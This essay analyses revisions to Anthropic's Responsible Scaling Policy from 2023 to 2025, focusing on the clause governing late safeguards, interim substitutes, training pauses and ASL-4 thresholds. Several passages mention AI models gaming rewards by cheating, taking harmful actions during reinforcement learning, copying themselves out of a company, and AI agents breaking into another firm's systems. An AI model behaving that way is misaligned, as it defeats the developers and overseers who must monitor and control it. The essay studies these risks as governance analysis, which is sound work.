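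Even if a case did arise, Anthropic would have to destroy very expensive model weights because its own executives had found their substitute inadequate, so the executives would have a strong reason not to reach that finding. Anthropic might have been more likely to follow a milder rule, such as a duty to lock the weights away until the security was ready.

Withdrawal is more realistic, because customers can't use a model that is locked away. If attackers keep finding ways past the filters, Anthropic may have no substitute good enough to keep the model in use. Even then, it could try blocking the whole dangerous subject or sending questions about it to an older model. It would have to withdraw the entire model only if it could not separate that subject from the rest.

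Anthropic predicted that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary", given the interim protections available. In 2023 it had based this prediction on the safety buffer, but it could no longer do so. The 2024 prediction depended on the substitutes being good enough, while Anthropic's teams were still building the ASL-3 deployment safeguards. Anthropic promised to rehearse for emergencies, including severe failures of a model's safeguards in which it might have to restrict access, but did not mention rehearsing a deletion.

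### Compliance by another route, or a last resort?

On a favourable reading, none of this makes anyone less safe. A hotel with a broken sprinkler system might pay guards to patrol the corridors all night. If the guards catch fires as reliably as the sprinklers would, the guests are just as safe and the hotel doesn't need to close. The pause in the 2023 policy was meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing or running without protection, so if a substitute provides that protection, there is no further reason to pause.

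This reading is more attractive because Anthropic applies the stronger safeguards to any model it can't clear, and many such models may be harmless. Withdrawing a product because Anthropic's testers needed another month would seriously disrupt the customers who relied on it and add very little safety.

On a less favourable reading, stopping has become a last resort. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training or holding back a new model until the safeguards were ready. Under the 2024 text, it looks for a substitute when the model already exists, and stops only if it finds none. If executives disagree about whether a filter is good enough, a model awaiting release under the 2023 rules remains unreleased, whereas a model already on the market remains available under section 6.2.

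If Anthropic judges honestly and competently whether a temporary substitute provides equal assurance, the public may be as well protected as it would be by a pause, even though stopping has moved from the start of the procedure to the end. But two executives make that judgement, and one of them runs the company that would lose revenue from a pause. Section 6.2 does not require a written case or an outside check. This is a weak basis for an exception that is safe only if the judgement is right.

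The less favourable reading also needs qualifying, because Anthropic already treated withdrawal as a last resort in 2023. The change would be larger for unreleased models, if section 6.2 lets Anthropic release them with interim measures. The document is unclear about this. Section 6.1 allows Anthropic to deploy or store a model if the model is far enough below the thresholds, or if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and further testing shows that they are enough. A model protected only by a substitute meets neither condition. The mentions of withdrawal and customer experience also suggest that Anthropic had existing products in mind.

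But section 6.2 covers "any scenario" in which the safeguards are late, and its first option is a temporary substitute. If the executives wanted to release a new model with interim measures, the section would not clearly stop them. Under another footnote, Anthropic follows the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous.

The test for substitutes has a similar problem. Interim measures must give the same assurance as ASL-3, but Anthropic imposes stronger restrictions only if it can't "adequately mitigate risk". The executives might consider a substitute adequate even though it gives less assurance than ASL-3. The stricter test should apply, because a measure that fails it isn't an interim measure by Anthropic's definition. Still, the executives could cite the looser phrase if they want to keep the model running.

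A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a LessWrong copy of the company's announcement, also objected to the rule, which they thought was for models that Anthropic had cleared and later found to be more capable than it had believed. To the commenter, interim measures seemed to permit "more or less indefinite deployment" of such a model, because Anthropic had not provided for the possibility that the full ASL-3 standard would prove intractable. They considered this slightly worse than the 2023 text, in which Anthropic had at least promised an investigation and a change of policy afterwards.

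The objection is right that the text sets no deadline, though a pause under the 2023 policy had none either. Indefinite deployment is harmless if the substitute continues to give equal assurance, but it may not, because attackers learn to get around safeguards. Anthropic requires yearly re-approval of the ASL-3 safeguards and could have required the same, or more frequent re-approval, for substitutes. A separate footnote also let Anthropic lower the Required Safeguards, the standard a substitute had to match, if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

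### What the changelog recorded

The changelog entry and Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) both describe the rewrite as more flexible and nuanced, and both say that Anthropic was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Whether Anthropic maintained its commitment depends on how the commitment is defined. In 2023, and again in May 2024, Anthropic tied it to the safeguards of a particular safety level. By that definition, the later 2024 text allowed Anthropic to continue without the promised safeguards. Anthropic maintained the commitment partly by defining it more broadly in that text, in terms of measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. A sound substitute is such a measure, so using one is consistent with the broader commitment.

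At least one later critic also treated the commitment as still in force after 2024. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counted a promise not to move ahead if that would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic abandoned with version 3.

The changelog lists eleven changes, several of which affect how often Anthropic would have to consider stopping. For example, the level of autonomy that had made a model ASL-3 in 2023 became only a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic tests further and speeds up its preparations. Anthropic said it no longer thought this level required ASL-3 safeguards. It also stopped asking the board to approve particular tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often for that to be practical.

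The changelog's eleven entries include changes to Anthropic's tests, but not the changes to what happens when safeguards are late. None mentions interim measures, or that Anthropic now tries a substitute before it withdraws a model. The changelog also omits that Anthropic no longer has to plan its finances for a pause. Anthropic introduced the entries as "the most notable changes" and did not claim that the list was complete, but in the same document it promised to record "any differences from the prior draft" in a changelog.

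One innocent explanation may be that the company regarded section 6.2 as a fuller version of its 2023 plan for underestimated models. If so, it overlooked how much more the new section covered, since the old plan applied only to models already in use.

Anthropic's account of its first year under the policy doesn't give a reason for the change either. Anthropic found that it had completed a round of tests three days late, replaced the sample autonomy tasks without updating the policy, and left out some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

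These are reasons to loosen the rules on testing. None of the lapses involved a safeguard that wasn't ready, so they don't explain why Anthropic needed substitutes. The nearest thing to a reason is the general principle, in the policy's introduction, that safeguards should be proportional to risk so that they don't hinder progress unnecessarily. That principle supports substitutes of equal strength, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic should be able to approve them with less scrutiny than the safeguards they replace.

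### The reviews of October 2024

Most outside criticism in October 2024 was about vagueness elsewhere in the document. It is still relevant to interim measures, because Anthropic can only be as strict about a substitute as it is about the standard the substitute has to match.

In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2024) accepted that it is hard to choose exact safeguards in advance and praised Anthropic for publishing its non-binding plans. But he thought general standards made the procedure for applying them very important, and that this procedure was little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He wanted strong third-party auditing.

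He also thought that the policy failed the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would be good enough when adopted by other AI companies, including those whose leaders didn't share Anthropic's concerns. Interim measures do especially badly on this test, because an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary will find it easy to believe that a quick filter is as good as the full standard.

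The organisation SaferAI objected to the loss of precise commitments. In a statement that a commenter quoted under *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Henry of SaferAI compared the old autonomy test, which had a 50 per cent pass mark, with the new threshold for AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it can fully automate an entry-level researcher's job or cause roughly a thousandfold rise in effective compute within a year. He also complained that Anthropic now described the aims of its safeguards instead of the safeguards themselves, and so asked the public to trust it. He had expected the policy to become more specific as the company gained experience.

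Stein-Perlman agreed only in part. He thought the research threshold was much higher than the old autonomy threshold and the deployment standard was somewhat weaker, but the weapons threshold and the security standard had not clearly weakened. He accepted that the policy was vaguer overall, though he pointed out that the old one had not been very precise either.

Another commenter replied that the new security standard was less vague where it mattered most, because Anthropic now named the kinds of attacker it had to stop and described how it would check its defences. Stein-Perlman changed his mind on this point. He concluded that more general commitments were better, because nobody yet knew which measures would work best and committing to specific ones would waste resources. He added that strong versions of such general commitments require outside auditing. His conclusion supports the idea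 of interim measures, but section 6.2 lacks the outside auditing he described.

In a similar exchange in the comments on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one critic wrote that everything now depended on the personal judgement of Amodei and Kaplan, and that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. The commenter who had worried about indefinite deployment replied that the executives could only approve or reject a report that argued the case, and could not clear a model by themselves. The critic withdrew part of the complaint. But the commenter had also noted that Anthropic requires no such report for interim measures, so this defence doesn't cover them.

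In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee responded to the demand for audits by saying they did not know of any third party that could carry them out. The employee also pointed to Anthropic's promise to seek comments from outside experts and its funding for new evaluators. Stein-Perlman replied that Anthropic could promise to give METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, early access and let it publish its findings.

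Someone from METR then said that METR could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice, but that its capacity was a smaller obstacle than the companies' willingness to share access and information. Reviewing a proposed testing procedure, or placing an observer inside the company, would take much less work than a full evaluation. Anthropic would probably need an interim measure at short notice, when METR would be least able to promise a full test. But reviewing the plan for that measure would also take much less work, and Anthropic already had to send the plan to its board and the Trust.

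## The 2024 text: the training pause that remained

In the third part of section 6.2, "Monitoring pretraining", Anthropic still promised to pause training. It said it would not train models at least as capable as one that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard. During pretraining, it would compare each new model with the earlier one. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would pause training until it had implemented the standard and established that the standard was sufficient for the new model.

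The training pause is in one respect the strictest part of section 6.2. Anthropic could protect an existing model with a temporary substitute for the missing safeguards, but the only way it listed to end a training pause was to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard itself.

### Working the rule

A footnote defines "comparable or greater" as at least 1x the effective compute of the old model. Suppose that model A has an effective compute of 1 and needs ASL-3 security, which isn't ready. Training of a new model, B, may continue at 0.8 but must pause at 1.0.

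The rule makes sense as a cap on what a thief could gain. A thief who can already steal A gains little by also stealing B at 0.8, but would gain more from B at 2.0. The rule does not protect A, and Anthropic has to deal with the risk of its theft under the rest of section 6.2.

This comparison can miss the ability that matters, because Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science. If model A needs protection because of its biology skills, and model B is better at biology but much worse at coding, B might score 0.9 on the mix and its training might continue.

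Because the standard had to be "sufficient for the model," finishing the ASL-3 work would not end the pause for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic expected such a model to need security that would stop even state attackers, which is more than ASL-3 provides. In October 2024 Anthropic was still writing the thresholds that would call for ASL-4, so nobody could say exactly when ASL-3 security would stop being sufficient.

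### From an alarm to a comparison

In 2023 Anthropic planned to pause at a warning threshold set below the dangerous level of capability, so that a dangerous model would never exist without protection. In 2024 the trigger became a comparison between a new model and one that Anthropic had already found to need protection. The rule could therefore stop the new model's training only after a model that needed protection already existed.

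Anthropic might also discover that A needs the standard while A is still in training. The sensible reading is that Anthropic must then pause A's training, since A is as capable as itself. But Anthropic described a comparison between two models and didn't mention this case.

The 2024 text differs from the 2023 policy, but less than it seems to, because a model can "need" the stronger standard without being dangerous. In the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team explained that a "red line" is the dangerous ability itself, and a "yellow line" is the test score past which Anthropic can no longer rule that ability out. Under the earlier system, as described in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a model that passed the yellow line triggered a pause in training and deployment. Under the 2024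 text, a model still needs the stronger standard if Anthropic can't rule the dangerous ability out. The policy therefore keeps a margin below the red line, but Anthropic no longer said how wide it should be.

The 2024 policy also moved the pause later. In 2023 the pause came after an alarming test result and before Anthropic had analyzed it. In 2024 Anthropic promised to pause only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had decided that a model needed the standard. It aimed to decide within about a month of the tests falling due, and training could continue in the meantime.

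Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it dropped the sixfold safety buffer because specific testing methods may go out of date and the science of testing was not mature enough for confident predictions about the "precise buffer" it should require. It still called this an aspirational goal. In place of the buffer, Anthropic would informally estimate how much a model's results might improve with further training and research before the next round of tests.

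This describes the problem fairly, since Anthropic had never shown how it arrived at six. But a company that doesn't know how large a margin it needs could also choose a larger one or test more often. Anthropic removed the number and kept the fourfold testing interval that the buffer was meant to cover.

Suppose Anthropic clears a model with effective compute 1, and the real threshold turns out to be at 1.5. The next full round of tests may not fall due until a model reaches 4, which is

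4 / 1.5 ≈ 2.7

times the effective compute at the threshold. The 1x rule doesn't help, because Anthropic hasn't yet found any model that needs the standard. A working sixfold buffer would have set off the alarm at 0.25, well before the first model finished training.

One remedy is that if a model is "just barely below" a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer can hold the next increase below fourfold until the ASL-3 measures are ready. In the example, the officer could stop the next run at 1.4, which would solve the problem if the officer knew the threshold was close and chose to act. The margin, which had been fixed, now depended on the officer's discretion. This power also fits awkwardly with the main rule, since Anthropic was supposed to clear a model only if it was sufficiently far below the threshold, and a model just barely below it would seem to fail that test.

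### Security alone is enough

Under the footnote that sets the 1x rule, Anthropic needs to meet only the ASL-3 Security Standard, not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, to continue training. Most of this follows from the 2023 text, which already tied training to the security safeguards and use to the deployment safeguards.

But the 2023 rules on internal use might have reached further. The ASL-3 deployment measures covered producing a model's outputs, inside or outside the company, but not "merely training or possessing" the model. Reinforcement learning involves both training a model and producing its outputs, and Anthropic had promised to log and monitor it, partly to catch unexpected attempts by a model to act in the real world. A strict reader could conclude that Anthropic had to have this monitoring ready before it began reinforcement learning on an ASL-3 model, even if nobody could steal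 the weights.

The 2023 policy is better read as requiring only the controls written for internal use before reinforcement learning began. If every deployment measure had to be ready before the model produced any output, experts would have to finish attacking the model before it was allowed to answer, which is impossible. On this reading, a late monitoring system could have delayed reinforcement learning in 2023. In 2024, Anthropic still wanted access controls and monitoring for internal use, but the footnote allowed it to continue training without them.

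Securing a model against theft doesn't stop it from causing harm while it trains, and events in 2026 suggest that this difference matters. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI tightened the rules for its own training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning with tools on models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity it monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem, since a model can learn to earn its reward by cheating or taking harmful actions.

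In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out a related change. In 2023, "containment" was supposed to cover both theft of a model and a model copying itself out of the company, whereas the 2024 text covered only "security". He added that the old ASL-3 requirements had hardly addressed escape. The narrower term matters more for later models. Anthropic expected to require a strong argument about the risk of misaligned goals before it could safely handle a model that automated AI research, but did not make that argument a condition for ending the training pause.

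### Does the rule cover reinforcement learning?

The most serious uncertainty in the clause is whether Anthropic could do more reinforcement learning on model A itself while the security measures were overdue.

There is a good case that it could. The heading refers to pretraining, and Anthropic promised to monitor "the model in pretraining". It also defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model. On this measure, A has an effective compute of 1 when pretraining ends and still has 1 after a year of reinforcement learning, however much it has improved. Stein-Perlman read the measure in this way when he quoted the rule on testing, and added the words "excluding post-training" in brackets. (Post-training is the general name for everything that follows pretraining, including reinforcement learning.)

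The case against starts from the clause's first sentence, where Anthropic said it "will not train" models with comparable or greater capabilities. Reinforcement learning is training, and if it works, A becomes more capable than the model that already needed protection. On this reading, the promise was not limited to pretraining, and the pretraining monitoring Anthropic described was one way to keep it.

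The broader reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because a thief could misuse a model's knowledge of biology whether the model learned it in pretraining or later. But the narrower reading fits the rule's details, and Anthropic gave no method for applying the 1x test to reinforcement learning. The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer would therefore have to decide which reading applies, and Anthropic would aim to clarify the rule in its next update.

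A second case may be worse. Suppose Anthropic stops pretraining B at 0.8, then uses reinforcement learning to improve it as much as doubling its pretraining would. B now performs like a model with effective compute of 1.6, but it has never reached 1.0 on the official measure. The narrow reading would allow this while A's security was still missing.

Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute was better for this purpose because it included improvements to fine-tuning as well as pretraining. In 2024, Anthropic explained that it set the six-month rule for new tests because it had no metric for the effect of fine-tuning and similar techniques. That rule determines when to test, but not when to pause.

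Elsewhere in the 2024 text, though, Anthropic was willing to use a rough number. To define a dangerous acceleration of AI research, it estimated that computation had grown by 4.2x a year, that better algorithms were worth a further 2.8x, and that post-training was worth another 3x. Together these make

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

times a year. The figure of 3x was informal, but Anthropic could have used something similar to decide roughly when a model's later training had carried it past A.

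Other rules might still slow further training of A. Anthropic had promised to reduce the interim risk from A to acceptable levels, and making A more capable while its weights are poorly protected would tend to increase that risk. If Anthropic had moved A's weights to an isolated network as an interim measure, a large reinforcement learning run might also be impractical, because it needs many machines to run the model. But these limits are indirect, and a company that wanted to continue would probably find a way around them.

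### How much ability comes from later training

Until about 2023, it was reasonable to judge a model mainly by its pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. It argues that developers have since made little progress in scaling up pretraining and have turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning on existing pretrained models.

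The closest public example of continuing to train model A comes from Cursor, which makes software for programmers. According to *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor built its new coding model with 20 times as much reinforcement learning as before on the same pretrained model, and used more computation for post-training than for pretraining the base model. Cursor reported that Composer 1.5 quickly overtook its predecessor on an internal set of real coding problems and kept improving. Cursor was advertising a product and ran its own test, so we should be cautious about the size of the gain. Still, the old and new models would score the same on a measure based only on pretraining.

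Larger developers have moved in the same direction. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. If this is right, someone watching only for a stronger pretrained model would have seen no cause for concern during that time.

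OpenAI's pause in 2026 also shows which training a developer now expects to be dangerous. To slow "the pace of scaling", OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held back a larger run for longer and, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), restarted it on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. The narrow reading of Anthropic's clause would not have required OpenAI to stop either run.

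The pretraining yardstick has some merit. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best performance developers can reach after post-training and finds that it rises steadily with pretraining compute. Pretraining may therefore be a good guide to a model's ceiling. If A and B have the same ceiling, treating them as equally dangerous could seem reasonable.

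But a model may be far less capable when Anthropic first tests it than it could become, and the gap over reinforcement learning concerns that later improvement. Anthropic's tests did allow for some later improvement, but only from techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without large custom infrastructure or confidential information. A major reinforcement learning run at Anthropic would go well beyond those techniques.

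Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or just makes it use its existing ones more reliably. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning contributes more directly to first-attempt success, while the chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts depends more on pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds real gains only when pretraining has not covered a task heavily and the practice problems are near the limit of what the model can do.

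Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer because so much depends on the base model. In experiments with three small models and artificial tasks, some models had mastered every step of a task but still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. After modest training on complete solutions, reinforcement learning led to substantial gains. These results don't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but they suggest that effective compute alone may not predict how much later training will add.

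The dispute matters less for Anthropic's purposes, because greater reliability can be dangerous by itself. In 2023, a model stayed at ASL-2 partly because its help with weapons was too unreliable to use. If a model gets each step of a ten-step plan right 80 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole plan right about 11 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, that rises to about 74 per cent. Reinforcement learning could produce that improvement without teaching the model any new facts.

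Cost is the strongest reason to think the gap is limited. The Oxford essay argues that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to related arguments by the philosopher Toby Ord, counters that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that its efficiency has probably improved a good deal since o1 and o3. Even an inefficient method can make a model more dangerous if a company is willing to pay for it.

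### Preparing for a pause

In 2024, Anthropic replaced its 2023 duty to plan its finances for a pause with a promise to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about possible pauses. This helps, because staff who have planned for a pause are less likely to demand an exception when it comes, but it doesn't provide money for computers left idle during the pause. The new promise also omits long delays between training a model and releasing it, which the 2023 duty had covered.

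The provisions closest to the earlier financial duty concern the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must review major contracts with deployment partners for consistency with the policy and oversee the allocation of sufficient resources to carry it out. A determined officer might use these powers to block a contract that would make a pause unaffordable, but neither power requires the company to keep money in reserve.

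Anthropic kept the drills, but its staff would now rehearse a pause after a model reached a Capability Threshold, rather than after "evaluation warning signs" as in the 2023 text. The new wording matches the move from an early alarm to a finding that a model already needs protection.

Anthropic also added an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it had followed the main procedural commitments. The review covered only procedure, so a reviewer might check whether Anthropic had held the drills but would not have to judge whether a particular training run should have stopped.

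### The broader promises

Anthropic described its commitment more broadly elsewhere in the same document. Its announcement described the "core commitment" as not training or deploying models without measures that keep risks below acceptable levels. In section 4.3, Anthropic wrote that it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling" if it could not show that it had met the ASL-3 Required Safeguards. Those safeguards cover both security and deployment for a model past the weapons threshold.

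The three statements have different consequences for training when only one kind of safeguard is late:

| Statement | Only security is late | Only deployment safeguards are late |
|---|---|---|
| Core commitment | No training unless other measures keep the risk acceptable | The same |
| Section 4.3 | Restrict further scaling | Restrict further scaling |
| Section 6.2 and its footnote | Pause pretraining at 1x | Training may continue |

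The second column is fairly easy to reconcile with section 4.3, since pausing at 1x is one way to restrict scaling. The third is harder to reconcile, because a reader of section 4.3 alone would expect Anthropic to limit training until its misuse filters were ready, while the footnote allows training to continue.

The footnote should probably prevail, because it deals with exactly this situation. Section 6.2 is also headed "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", so Anthropic may have meant section 4.3 only as a pointer to that section. Section 4.3 still helps the broader reading on reinforcement learning. In 2023 Anthropic defined scaling as broadly increasing the capabilities of AI systems, and more reinforcement learning on model A would clearly count. But Anthropic didn't repeat that definition in 2024, and "restrict" could mean a smaller run as easily as no run at all.

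Anthropic could reasonably argue that the core commitment is consistent with the footnote. If the weights are secure and no customer can use the model, the risk of misuse may be acceptable even though the filters aren't ready. The argument is much weaker for a model that can do damage during reinforcement learning, because that risk exists even if nobody steals the weights and no customer has access.

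## The 2025 texts: the same clause with different triggers

Anthropic amended its policy twice in 2025, in March and May, but left Section 6.2, the clause on late safeguards, as it was in October 2024 except for two footnote numbers. The clause applies only when a model needs the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic hasn't finished them, and other parts of the policy define both conditions. In March, Anthropic changed which abilities require which safeguards, and in May it reduced what it had to do to finish the security safeguards.

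### The March thresholds

Anthropic kept the weapons threshold of October 2024 and named it CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Above it, Anthropic added CBRN-4, for a model that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state that already has expert teams, for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. As a working definition, Anthropic asked whether the model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This definition covers only biological weapons, so it gives little idea of how Anthropic would judge a model that mainly helped with nuclear weapons.

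Anthropic also split its threshold for AI research and development (AI R&D) in two. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job, and AI R&D-5 covered the ability to dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Threshold | Ability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 Security and Deployment Standards |
| CBRN-4 | Substantial help to a state weapons programme | Anthropic expects to require both ASL-4 standards, and will describe them later |
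| AI R&D-4 | Full automation of an entry-level researcher's job | ASL-3 Security Standard and an affirmative case |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatic acceleration of AI progress | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard; Anthropic also expects to require an affirmative case |

The numbering is confusing because a model at AI R&D-4 needs ASL-3 security. An affirmative case is a written argument in which Anthropic identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explains how it has reduced them to acceptable levels.

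The split made the policy stricter for dramatic acceleration and looser for the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. In October, Anthropic had set ASL-3 security as the minimum for both, but expected to need protection against state attackers, "especially" for dramatic acceleration. In March, it raised the minimum for dramatic acceleration to ASL-4. It kept the minimum at ASL-3 for entry-level research work and no longer mentioned expecting to need more.

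This affects the training pause, which can't end until ASL-3 security is sufficient for the model. For a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job, ASL-3 security probably wouldn't have been sufficient under the October text but presumably would be under the March text. The pause could therefore end once Anthropic can keep out criminal gangs, whereas before it might have lasted until Anthropic could keep out hostile states.

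By contrast, Anthropic strengthened its commitment to an affirmative case. In October it only expected to require one, but in March it promised to write one for any model at AI R&D-4. However, section 6.2 gives no specific consequence if the case is late. A temporary substitute has to match one of the ASL-3 standards, and the training pause depends on ASL-3 security, but the affirmative case isn't part of either standard. In February 2026, Anthropic described the duty as applying "once models cross" the threshold, which suggests that staff could use a model that automates research before Anthropic had finished writing the argument that this was safe.

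### The promise to define the next level

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training an ASL-3 model. That way, testers would know which dangerous abilities to look for before anyone built a model that might have them. In the March 2025 changelog, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" this commitment. It explained that dangerous abilities don't naturally come in discrete levels, so defining the tests one level at a time would add unnecessary complexity.

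The observation about levels is correct, as the mismatched numbers in the table suggest, but it only justifies attaching the tests to thresholds instead of levels. Anthropic could have promised to publish its tests for CBRN-4 before training a model past CBRN-3. That promise would have been no more complicated than the original.

Anthropic could have used a better argument from the previous October, when it stopped relying on tests fixed in advance because they might miss new risks or prove too cautious. This is a real drawback of writing tests early, but writing them late has one too. Anthropic still has to show that an ASL-3 model is well short of the next threshold, so its staff will need tests of some kind. They may now choose those tests while a finished model is waiting for release, when a demanding test would hurt the company most.

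Anthropic replaced the old commitment with two new ones. It would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. It would also set out the safeguards for each threshold as early as it could, and "at minimum before training or deploying" a model that reached that threshold.

Under the 2023 text, if Anthropic paused training after an ASL-3 alarm, it had to secure the weights and define ASL-4 before resuming. After March 2025, it still had to add to the policy any thresholds for which the new safeguards would be insufficient, but it had largely done so already by publishing CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. The change kept the duty to define the dangerous abilities but dropped the duty to define the tests for them. It also let Anthropic leave the ASL-4 safeguards undescribed until a model was about to need them.

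The old promise had lost most of its force more than five months before Anthropic recorded in the changelog that it was dropping it. In section 5 of the October text, Anthropic promised to add the thresholds for ASL-4 and to test an ASL-3 model against them before deploying it. It set no such deadline for training and did not promise to publish the tests.

The new deadline is also hard to apply. Anthropic has to describe the safeguards before it trains a model that reaches the threshold, but it usually finds out what a model can do by training it. If testers forecast that the next model will fall short of CBRN-4 but it reaches that threshold, Anthropic will have missed the deadline unintentionally. If it had kept defining safeguards one level ahead, it could have made the same forecasting error and still had the definitions ready.

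The October text had an earlier and more practical deadline for AI research. Anthropic would specify the safeguards for the research threshold in more detail when a model reached a checkpoint, defined as being able to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March, Anthropic met part of this promise early by saying what the affirmative case for AI R&D-4 should contain. But it dropped the checkpoint as the deadline for the rest, so a model could pass it before Anthropic had described ASL-4 security.

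The dropped promise drew attention in May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model, Claude Opus 4. Critics objected that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 without defining ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the thresholds for ASL-4. The critics answered that the 2023 promise had also covered the warning tests.

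Anthropic has the better case on whether it breached the policy, because it withdrew the promise before the release. The critics are right about what it withdrew, and right that a promise provides much less assurance if the company can cancel it shortly before it applies. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, and pointed to the procedure for amendments. That procedure requires the board's approval, but the board can still remove a commitment just before it would become burdensome.

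### When the missing safeguards are ASL-4

In October 2024, section 6.2 covered only missing ASL-3 safeguards, which made sense because Anthropic had not yet defined any thresholds for ASL-4. From March 2025 it had two thresholds that pointed to ASL-4, but the clause still covered only missing ASL-3 safeguards.

Suppose Anthropic has finished all its ASL-3 safeguards and is selling a model with them in place. Six months later, testers can no longer show that the model is well short of CBRN-4. Anthropic now has to treat it as a model that could help a state build weapons, but the ASL-4 safeguards don't exist.

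Read literally, section 6.2 does not apply, because Anthropic has implemented everything the clause mentions. A model needing ASL-4 safeguards also needs the ASL-3 ones, but the duty to reduce interim risk lasts only until the ASL-3 safeguards are in place, and here they already are. So Anthropic would have no duty under this clause to find a substitute, withdraw the model or delete its weights.

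Other parts of the document partly fill the gap. The follow-up tests for ASL-4 use the procedure in section 3. Under that procedure, if the testers can't show that the model is safely below a threshold, Anthropic will upgrade to ASL-3 and then confirm that the model doesn't need ASL-4. In the example, Anthropic has already upgraded to ASL-3 and has just failed to confirm that the model doesn't need ASL-4, so following the procedure would return it to where it started.

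Section 6.1 allows Anthropic to "deploy or store" a model above an existing threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards are in place and the model is sufficiently far from the next set of thresholds. The model in the example fails the second condition. If section 6.1 lists the only circumstances in which Anthropic may deploy or store such a model, Anthropic would have to delete this one. That would be far harsher than the treatment of a model that lacks ASL-3 safeguards, where Anthropic may first try a substitute for them.

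Anthropic probably didn't intend that result. It introduced section 6.1 as a summary of earlier commitments and gave no procedure or deadline for a model that stops meeting the conditions. The section is a good reason not to release a new model that may have reached CBRN-4, but a weaker basis for requiring Anthropic to withdraw or destroy one already in use.

For training, the best candidate is the rule in section 6.2 that ASL-3 security must be sufficient for the model. If a model needs ASL-4 security, ASL-3 security isn't sufficient, so under this wording a pause could not end. But the clause's opening sentence limits it to cases where ASL-3 safeguards are missing. If Anthropic already has them, it could argue that the pause never begins.

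Section 4.3 has a similar weakness. Once Anthropic has met the ASL-3 safeguards, it may deploy and train models above the threshold "provided we have also conducted a follow-up capability assessment". Taken alone, this only requires Anthropic to conduct the assessment, whatever the result. Section 5 makes clear that the assessment is meant to show that the model is far enough from the next thresholds, so a failed one shouldn't count. But Anthropic didn't specify what happens after a failure.

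Anthropic didn't limit its drills for pausing training to ASL-3, so it evidently expected that it might need to pause at a higher threshold. However, the drills don't establish when a pause should begin.

The core commitment in the introduction is the broadest protection, and it clearly covers a model past CBRN-4. A reader who takes the commitment seriously would expect Anthropic to hold back such a model, whatever the wording of section 6.2. But Anthropic would have to decide for itself what to do about an existing model, and how quickly.

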